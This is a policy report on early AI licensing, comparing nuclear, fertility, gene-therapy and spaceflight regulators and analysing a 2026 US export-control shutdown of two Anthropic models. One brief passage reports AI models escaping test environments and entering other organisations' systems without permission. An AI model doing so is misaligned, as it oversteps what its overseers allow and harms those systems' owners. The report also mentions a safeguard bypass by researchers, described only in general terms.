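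Outside funding means paying for the regulator, and for the researchers who check its work, with money that the industry doesn't control. Wei and colleagues recommend this for AI policy generally. Their evidence is mostly about universities, where researchers rely on companies for grants and computing power, though one interviewee said that some government posts also depend on money from outside government. A regulator with little to decide has another reason to avoid application fees, because it would lose money whenever it exempted harmless models. Taxes would remove this incentive to keep harmless models under review, but they would give politicians more control over the budget.

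The evidence for making decisions public is better. American agencies must usually publish draft rules and invite comments, and Moss and Carpenter cite case studies in which this helped public-interest groups keep up with better-funded companies. At the Department of Transportation, comments from state and local officials seem to have offset those from businesses. If an AI regulator published its tests and reasons, outsiders could also judge whether its approvals meant anything. But disclosure alone won't do much to curb industry influence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements were enough, and one thought publishing lists of lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly.

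Regular review by the legislature works when voters care, as they did about Love Canal, so it would probably be weakest during a plateau. A law could partly make up for this by requiring an independent report whenever the regulator goes, say, three years without refusing or changing anything. Courts are also a check, but mainly against excessive strictness, because a company that loses a licence can sue, while a member of the public who thinks the tests are too lax may have no right to.

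Expertise can also protect a regulator from capture. A comparison described by Moss and Carpenter found that three American public health agencies had kept more independence from industry than the federal firearms bureau, partly because they had built up their own scientific expertise. The comparison covers only four agencies, which differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a government worried about capture should fund testers before it funds the processing of applications.

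## How did regulators in other fields fare when they were built early or had little to do?

Older technologies provide the best evidence on how regulators cope when they have little to do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went 34 years without approving a new plant, then took almost four years to approve the next one. Britain's fertility regulator handled a radical new technique without a new agency, though Parliament first had to change the law. An American committee on genetic engineering phased out its reviews as the feared harms failed to appear. Since 2004, Congress has barred most passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight. The nuclear case looks like the strongest evidence against an early AI licence, though much of what went wrong there had causes other than the regulator.

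### Nuclear power: 34 years between approvals

The NRC took over the licensing of civilian reactors in 1975. After approving a new plant in 1978, it approved no other until 9 February 2012, when it voted 4–1 to let Southern Company build two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had nearly halted new orders, according to CBS News' *Nuclear regulators OK 1st new plant since '78*.

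The NRC was idle in those years only in reviewing new plants. It still supervised the reactors already running, of which 94 remain, and extended many of their licences by 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) gives these figures and most of the history that follows. The agency charges annual fees to the plants it supervises, so their owners, and probably their customers, helped to fund it through the lull.

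By late 2008, companies had announced plans for up to 30 new reactors. The review of Vogtle took almost four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Approval for first nuclear new build in America*. The regulator caused part of that delay. Nuclear Street's *NRC Approves Vogtle Reactor Construction* (2012) reported that the licence had to wait for a separate review of the reactor's design, which ran late while officials studied changes to help it withstand an aircraft crash.

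The longer delays came after the NRC had approved the reactors. In 2012, the two Vogtle reactors were expected to start as early as 2016 and 2017. They began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late and far over budget. In South Carolina, the owners of two identical reactors abandoned them half-built in 2017. The NRC licensed six more reactors between 2015 and 2017, and those licences are still valid, but nobody has announced plans to use them. Slow approval can't explain why these six haven't been built, because the companies already have permission. Gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing. Official estimates for plants opening in 2031 still put nuclear power at 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7.7 for gas and 5.8 for solar.

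The agency's charges were also small compared with the cost of the projects. NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) reports that past reviews took 179,395 staff hours on average to certify a reactor design, and 89,261 hours plus $5m for contractors for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, a design review comes to about $57m and a licence review to about $33m. The licence figure is about 0.3% of the $12bn in federal loan guarantees that Vogtle received.

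Preparing an application costs much more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500m and two million hours of labour on the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The NRC then finished its technical review in 42 months, as scheduled. Only part of the $500m was a cost of regulation. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) points out that most of the $800m that some people thought a licence cost would go on making sure that the design worked. A sensible company would do much of that anyway. NuScale's first planned plant failed in 2023 because local utilities didn't commit to buying enough of its electricity.

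These fees and review times show only that licensing itself was a minor part of the industry's trouble. They don't show that nuclear regulation was cheap, because they leave out the cost of safety rules that affect how much steel and concrete a plant needs and how often builders must redo their work.

The quiet years probably did more damage to the NRC's rules. Its staff had worked almost entirely on reactors cooled by ordinary water. By 2019 a Senate committee thought the licensing system was so focused on these reactors that it could delay other designs, and Congress ordered a new framework. The NRC approved the final version seven years later, on 25 March 2026. An AI regulator could make the same mistake during a plateau if every model it saw worked roughly the same way. Its rules might fit those models well but be of little use for whatever ended the plateau.

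### How the NRC got faster

The NRC's fees may have made it harder for the agency to prepare. It charges applicants by the hour for the full cost of their reviews, and an agency funded this way has little to spend on preparing for applications that haven't been filed yet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, argued that this fee model limited the agency's resources and flexibility.

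Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to work more efficiently and charge developers of advanced reactors less. The hourly rate for these developers fell from $318 to $148 in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025). For a design that took the average number of hours, that would save about $30m, or 6% of what NuScale spent on its application. Faster decisions are probably worth more to applicants than this discount.

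The NRC's decisions got faster after President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and meet strict deadlines. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, a permit for a small reactor at Clinch River after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. In November the NRC issued a permit for four gas-cooled reactors in Texas, meeting its 18-month schedule. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) describes several features of the Texas project that the agency had never approved before, including a core made of fuel pebbles.

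The comparison with Vogtle makes the reformed agency look better than it should, because Vogtle's licence covered both building and operating the plant, while the owners of the new projects must apply again before they load fuel. Clinch River has no construction date because its owner is still negotiating over who will pay.

Some of the extra speed came from less outside scrutiny. Hearings at which opponents challenge an application often took years, and a new rule is meant to finish most of them in about one year and the simplest in six months. Another rule limits the NRC's independent committee of safety experts to new and important questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Neither change is obviously dangerous, since experts may add little to repeat reviews of a familiar design. But no reactor approved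 under the new timetable has operated yet, so nobody knows whether the faster reviews miss anything.

The government also bypassed the NRC. The Energy Department used its own legal authority to approve test reactors, and four of them achieved a sustained chain reaction by a deadline of 4 July 2026. In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies rely on such approvals when they apply for a commercial licence. This precedent should worry supporters of an early AI licence, because if the regulator is slow when demand returns, a president in a hurry may turn to another agency for approvals.

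### Fertility treatment: new techniques under an old licence

The world's first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Britain in July 1978. In 1982 the government appointed an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The inquiry recommended in 1984 that an independent body oversee fertility clinics and embryo research.

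From 1985, before Britain had a law on IVF, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a joint voluntary licensing authority, whose papers are listed in AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, 12 years after the first IVF birth, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) opened in August 1991. The voluntary body covered about half of those 12 years.

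The Act required clinics and embryo researchers to get a licence, with prison sentences of up to ten years for some violations. Many of them wanted licensing. *Milestones in IVF*, by the leading clinic Bourn Hall, describes a real fear that IVF and embryo research would be stopped without an act of Parliament, and says that the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards campaigned for the bill. A licence made the clinics' work clearly legal at a time when many people wanted to ban it, which was a better reason to want one than protection from competitors. AI companies don't face the threat of a ban to the same extent, so they have less to gain from a licence.

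The HFEA always had work, because clinics needed licences and inspections every year. Its hardest test so far has been mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the structures that power the body's cells, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe disease. In pronuclear transfer, the version used in Britain, doctors remove the nucleus from a donor's fertilised egg and replace it with the main DNA from the parents' fertilised egg, so the child has DNA from three people.

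*Relatively (im) material*, a study of the policy debate, describes how researchers at Newcastle University got a licence in 2005 to study the technique and reported some success in 2008. Parliament amended the Act that year so that the government could permit the treatment later without passing another full statute. Parliament approved the necessary regulations in 2015, and the HFEA could then license a clinic and decide each patient's case.

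By July 2025 the HFEA had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and four more were pending, according to *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*. Eight babies had been born, including identical twins, and one more pregnancy was under way. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* reports that 22 patients had started the procedure and that 0 to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood was faulty. Only Britain and Australia have legislated for the technique, according to *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA*.

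This is the most encouraging of the four cases for people who want to build a regulator early. Britain already had inspectors, licensed clinics and an agency, the HFEA, that was used to difficult decisions, so it could add a new technique without starting again. The HFEA had also stayed in practice through its ordinary work. An AI regulator with few approvals to decide would lack that practice unless it had other useful work, such as testing models or investigating incidents.

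The approval record is harder to interpret, because a regulator that approves every application may have added nothing or may have deterred weak applications. The clinic offered the technique only to women for whom testing embryos was unlikely to be enough, and it may have held back weak applications because it knew that the HFEA would examine them.

The process was also very slow by AI standards. Twenty years passed between the first research licence and the published results, though some of that time went on research that made the technique safer. A wait of years may be acceptable for a treatment that a few dozen women have sought, but an approval that took that long would be useless for a model that its developer will replace in six months.

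### Recombinant DNA: review that shrank in steps

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause an epidemic. In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The following year scientists met at Asilomar in California and called for strict controls until they understood the risks better. The NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

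The committee only advised the NIH's director and couldn't license anyone. But laboratories had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money, so for many researchers the committee's review worked like an approval requirement.

The harms didn't appear, and during the late 1970s and early 1980s the NIH moved more of the work to local committees, removed duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* recounts. By 1982 the NIH committee's work was partly winding down, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Then the report *Splicing Life* suggested that the committee could review plans to put new DNA into people, and in 1983 the committee agreed to take a role.

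Taking on gene transfer into people was probably a good use of the NIH committee, because the procedure raised new dangers and the members understood the science. The move could look like an agency searching for work, but the NIH published the plan for comment before adopting it, which made it easier to distinguish from mission creep.

The new reviews were strict at first. In 1988 the committee split over the first proposal to put a foreign gene into a patient. The researcher in charge recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the NIH's director wanted a unanimous decision. The committee approved the trial in December by 13–0, with one abstention. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist, then sued over the review, and the first patient had to wait until 22 May 1989, seven months after the director's demand.

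*How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes how the NIH later reduced these reviews. From 1995 the NIH and the FDA jointly chose which trials the committee should examine. In 1999 a patient died in a gene therapy trial, and scrutiny increased again. In 2013 the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, a scientific body, whether the committee still needed to review individual trials. The Institute's experts, led by Gostin, recommended that the committee review only truly novel ones. New rules in 2016 therefore limited the committee to cases such as those with an unknown risk, and it reviewed about 1% of trials. It stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019.

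The NIH provides the best example of an approval regime winding down. It used evidence to decide what no longer needed review, exempted the least dangerous work first, and could still tighten the rules after an accident. An AI regulator could similarly exempt models that resemble many it has already found safe. That would avoid much of the cost of an idle regime without abolishing it.

The process was slow, however. Thirty years passed between the first patient and the end of the committee's case reviews, and some requirements lasted well after people had stopped finding problems. In *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012) counted more than 100 local reviews in ten years for the HIV vaccines of a single NIH centre. NIH-funded trials of another vaccine still needed such reviews after it had been used in people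 for more than 20 years. Enama and colleagues worked at the NIH and wanted to end the requirement, but many of the reviews do seem to have been repetitive.

It also mattered that the NIH was removing a second layer of approval. Researchers still need the FDA's permission before they test a gene therapy on people, and local committees still check each trial. If Congress abolished an AI licence, there might be no other review in place.

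The 2019 changes also ended the duty to register trials with the NIH and closed a national database of gene transfer studies, according to Young. The NIH renamed the committee and gave it the broader job of advising on emerging biotechnologies. In May 2025, six years after the committee lost its power over individual trials, its members learned that the government was closing it as part of an efficiency drive. They met for the last time that September. Governments that plan to switch off an approval regime but keep its experts should probably protect the experts' budget in law.

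### Spaceflight: a ban on passenger safety rules

In the United States, companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a spacecraft, and the agency sets rules for the crew's training and health. But Congress decided in 2004 that for eight years the FAA should not regulate the safety of the people on board, so that the young space tourism industry could develop without heavy rules. To protect passengers, the law requires only that companies tell them about the risks in writing, though the FAA may act against a design or practice that has caused, or nearly caused, a serious injury or death.

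Congress has repeatedly extended this "learning period". In early 2023 it was due to end that October, according to Axios' *Private human spaceflight's future hangs on looming regulation* (2023). Congress then extended it in a stopgap spending law, as SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* reported. Congress moved the end date first to January 2024, then to May 2024, January 2025 and January 2028. If the latest date holds, the period will have lasted 23 years instead of the original eight.

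The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026) finds that no tourist or government astronaut has died on a commercial spaceflight, though a test flight killed one pilot and injured another in 2014. The industry is still too small for this good record to show much about how safe the flights are.

In 2015 Congress told the FAA to help the industry write voluntary safety standards. Eight years later the FAA described progress as "not as advanced as expected", and in 2024 the government's auditors also called it slow. The FAA had published signs for judging whether the industry was ready for regulation, but admitted that nobody could measure them. Companies had little reason to hurry, because finished standards would have brought regulation closer.

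People also disagree about whether to stop waiting. In 2023, an independent assessment by the RAND Corporation recommended that Congress let the period expire, and the FAA said that it and the industry were ready. But in April 2025, an industry committee found no urgent need for new rules because companies were still at an early stage. That argument could justify an extension for as long as the industry stays small.

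Fisher's condition for option value is that waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker learns something, and it is therefore only partly met here. The ban probably saved companies money. But a government that wants to learn by waiting needs to say in advance what it wants to find out and require companies to provide that information. This matters for any AI law with an expiry date or trigger.

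Rules would still take time after the ban ended. In 2024 the FAA estimated that, without another extension, final rules would take effect around April 2028, more than three years later. On a similar timetable, if the ban ended in January 2028, rules would follow in 2031 or later. A bad accident could make Congress demand them much sooner, and the FAA would have to write them in a rush. The FAA has long experience of licensing launches, but its industry advisers doubted that it had enough staff and money for this extra job.

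### The four cases compared

| Regulator | When it was built | Cost of the quiet years | Readiness when tested | Ability to scale down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1975, with reactors already running | Annual fees from existing plants, and rules that suited only older designs | Almost four years for Vogtle; 14 months for a simpler permit in 2026 | Weak until Congress and the president demanded change in 2024–26 |
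| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | 1985 as a voluntary body, 1991 under a statute | Low, because clinics always needed inspecting | Good, once Parliament had allowed the new technique | Untested |
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | 1974, before any known accident | Months of delay for the first trial, and many repeated reviews | Good: it took on gene therapy and became stricter after a death | Good but slow; case reviews ended in 2019 |
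| FAA rules for space passengers | Launch licences exist, but the law has barred most passenger rules since 2004 | Low for companies, with slow progress on standards | Untested; rules would take over three years | Nothing to scale down yet |

The fertility and genetic engineering bodies coped best, and both had regular contact with the newest work in their fields. The NRC mostly saw old designs, and the FAA could not write the passenger rules it was supposed to be learning about. This fits the earlier evidence that Britain's AI testers kept their skills by testing models, even though they had no licences to decide. But the pattern rests on only four cases, and the agencies differ in many other ways.

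### Why AI could turn out differently

Four cases can't show how often an early regulator succeeds. These are well known partly because the agencies lasted long enough to have a history, while a regulator that was abolished after three years or never built is much easier to overlook. The effect of the lull in reactor approvals after 1978 on the NRC is also partly guesswork, because no one can observe how the agency would have developed if approvals had continued.

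None of the four agencies faced a sudden catastrophe in a field where it had been idle. The Three Mile Island accident happened only about a year after the last approval, when the NRC had not yet gone long without new plants to judge, and it helped prolong the gap in approvals. The gene therapy death in 1999 was a tragedy for one family but didn't threaten the public. These cases therefore provide fairly good evidence about the downsides of having a regulator in place while waiting, but almost none about the disaster that supporters of early AI licensing want to prevent.

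AI also moves much faster. The time horizons that METR measures would grow about ninefold at their recent rate during a 14-month review like the one for Clinch River, but would barely change during a plateau. The older cases are therefore a better guide to a plateau than to its end. The NRC had years of notice that nuclear power was reviving, because companies announced their plans early and reactors take a decade to build. A new training method could end an AI plateau within months.

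The number of companies matters too. The NRC's reviews of reactor designs average 179,395 hours, or about 100 years of work for one person. One such review would occupy the whole staff of Britain's AI Security Institute for a year, and reviewing 15 models a year at that rate would take 1,500 people. Testing a model shouldn't take nearly that long, but an approval process designed for a few huge projects could still fail if cheaper chips brought in dozens of applicants.

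The genetic engineering committee handled many more projects than the NRC by leaving routine reviews to committees at universities and hospitals. An AI regulator could similarly let developers' own safety teams review familiar models. But those teams work for companies that may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model, so they have a much stronger reason to approve it than a university committee usually has to approve a colleague's experiment.

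## What happened in 2026 when a capability surprise came before a licensing law?

The older regulators offer little evidence about how a government copes when a dangerous capability appears before the law is ready for it. The United States faced that problem in 2026, when it had a small testing centre but no licensing body. It used a private letter under export-control law to get two of the world's most capable AI models switched off within three days of their release, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. Supporters and opponents of early licensing can both cite the episode in support of their position.

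### A voluntary review

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos came as a surprise in April. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let CAISI test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

The White House was also drafting an executive order. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that President Trump postponed the order because he worried it would hold back innovation, then signed it two weeks later, on 2 June.

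The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the government got no veto and that developers still decided when to release. It also warned clients that the voluntary terms might later become conditions in government contracts.

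Trump explicitly stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for a new model. But that disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, seven weeks before the voluntary review was due, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### How an export-control letter became a recall

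Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

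In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls such a letter an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, tell a single company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export, without the usual draft rule and public comments. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

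Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. That included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The United States now had an approval regime for two models from one company.

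The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two grounds. The first was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might use, which applies to a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners.

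It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as the technology itself is not transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the government did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares Fable with ordinary software. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States covers the source code that programmers write but exempts the machine-readable version, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. A Fable user sees even less, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only its answers.

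The government could argue that foreign companies can train their own models on a leading model's answers, so access may leak some of the technology. Rozenshtein also thinks some answers might count as controlled technology if they would help someone build a cyberweapon, and he called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Anthropic obeyed the letter within hours, so it took effect without a court having to settle the matter.

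### What evidence and appeal the letter required

Lutnick was not required to give evidence and gave none. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described their concern only verbally.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions from a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said he didn't need their agreement for a letter of this kind. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that the head of Amazon had complained to the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said CAISI was responsible for assessing the models.

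The only immediate recourse was private negotiation. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Even a fast court would have struggled to do much in that time, so a company in Anthropic's position has to persuade the officials who issued the letter.

Some members of Congress objected sooner. Representative Sam Liccardo's office described the action on 18 June, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

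### The dispute over the bypass

The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also showed how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after the company refused. He thought the bypass could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

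Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of an attack. Although the government had just stopped the product, Anthropic said that the government's own researchers at CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

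The important question is how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic has published the better evidence on this, but it has an obvious interest in the answer, and the government published nothing to compare it with. Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model, is harder to judge because Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

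Anthropic's earlier publicity didn't help it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to eventually believe it.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, according to DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

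### Requests, unpublished rules and a pledge

On the day of the partial settlement, another developer announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners, which it called a short-term step. Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but the description fits OpenAI, which the Cato Institute says delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the White House's reported request. The government didn't need to send a letter this time. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

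The review that Trump had ordered was ready in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the test and the threshold for covered models were classified. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish the unclassified parts either. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described the contents based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but didn't clearly define either phrase. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. During the 30-day review, a covered model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limits on which employees could use it.

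The companies at the meeting accepted this arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller developers weren't there and couldn't read the rules. That will widen the advantage experienced firms already have.

By then, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had got out of their test environments, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls,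 an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

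The companies' commitments had no dates until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could start in December and report after the company had replaced the model being audited.

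| Instrument in 2026 | Could the government stop a model with it? | Could the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | No | Yes |
| Export-control letter, 12 June | Yes | Only after a leak |
| Request to delay a release, June | Only if the company agreed | No |
| Review framework, August | No | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Yes |

### Would a licensing body have done better?

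The Fable 5 episode in June can test the narrow claim that a government without a licensing law will improvise and do it badly. It can't show what an American licensing body would have done, because none existed, or how much damage a licence would have prevented, because Anthropic knew of no harm from the bypass. It is also poor evidence about how a regulator would behave through a plateau, since capabilities were rising fast at the time.

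Even while complaining about the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Amodei had already argued, in an essay published days before the letter, that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's support is weak evidence that licensing serves the public, because a licence could also hold back its rivals. It is better evidence that a company can prefer a strict but predictable power to an unpredictable one.

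The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers drug-style approval deeply flawed and expects it to bring regulatory capture and political interference. Yet it called the improvised process "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than an open one. The Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds connected to specific risks and give reasons that others can criticise. Companies can appeal its decisions, and Congress has defined what it may do. Anthropic had none of these protections. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits the regulator's power. That falls well short of endorsing licences, but it is a concession that the government can end up approving models even without a licensing law.

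The government also had poor remedies to choose from. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it has no standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and no proportionate response when it finds one, so it uses blunt tools. Export law restricted access by nationality, though a bypass is just as dangerous when an American uses it. A regulator with better-designed powers could have given Anthropic a week to install a filter and let vetted users keep their access, which is roughly where the two sides ended up after 18 days. The blunt approach may also do lasting harm. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that foreign customers who can lose a model overnight have a reason to buy one from another country.

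### The case that the government managed without one

With the staff it had at CAISI, the government took three days to stop the models and less than three weeks to settle the dispute. In the hypothetical example used earlier, even trained staff needed half a year to respond to a surprise. If existing laws can usually allow a response as quick as the one in 2026, a permanent approval regime adds less than its supporters think.

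But export controls worked so fast because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. Nobody can switch off an open model once its developer has published it. A licence could prevent the release, while an export control letter would help only if it arrived beforehand. The summer framework exempts open models. So the June shutdown is a decent argument against requiring approval for models a company can withdraw, but not against requiring it for open models.

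A licensing law might have been misused just as readily. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and in March the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but if they did, a licensing law would have given them a chance to do so again with every new model.

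Cato replies that a statute can require reasons and allow appeals. That would help, but export controls also have a statute, and it didn't prevent Commerce from applying a rule about hostile military intelligence to Anthropic's British and Canadian customers. Anthropic gave in the same evening, and legal limits protect a company only if a court can enforce them before the company gives in.

A licensing body also probably wouldn't have caught the problem. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards and found no method that worked broadly. A licensing body relying on the same testers would probably have approved the model and then faced the same report from Amazon three days later. What mattered in June was the power to withdraw a model after release, which the EU's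 AI Office has without any licensing.

Any regulator would also need to decide how serious a bypass must be to warrant action, because without a standard it could justify any decision. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, observes that every model has flaws to patch, so a government that can act on any flaw can shut down any laboratory. Anthropic itself doubts that perfect safeguards are possible at present, so a regulator that insisted on them would approve nothing.

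After the shutdown, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, started drafting a standard for scoring bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. The criteria are sensible, and a regulator could have used them in June. But the companies wrote them because the government hadn't, and a future licensing body may well adopt them, which would let the industry shape its regulator before the regulator exists.

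Licensing would also delay releases. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold tied to the largest training run would catch about 15 models a year. If each had to wait 30 days for approval, licensing would take away 450 days of availability a year. The June shutdown took away at most 38 days, 19 for each of two models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to licensing, because a company can do other work while it waits, whereas a sudden recall disrupts customers who already depend on the product. But most of the 15 models would probably be harmless, and the improvised process would have to misfire on June's scale nearly 12 times a year to take away as many days.

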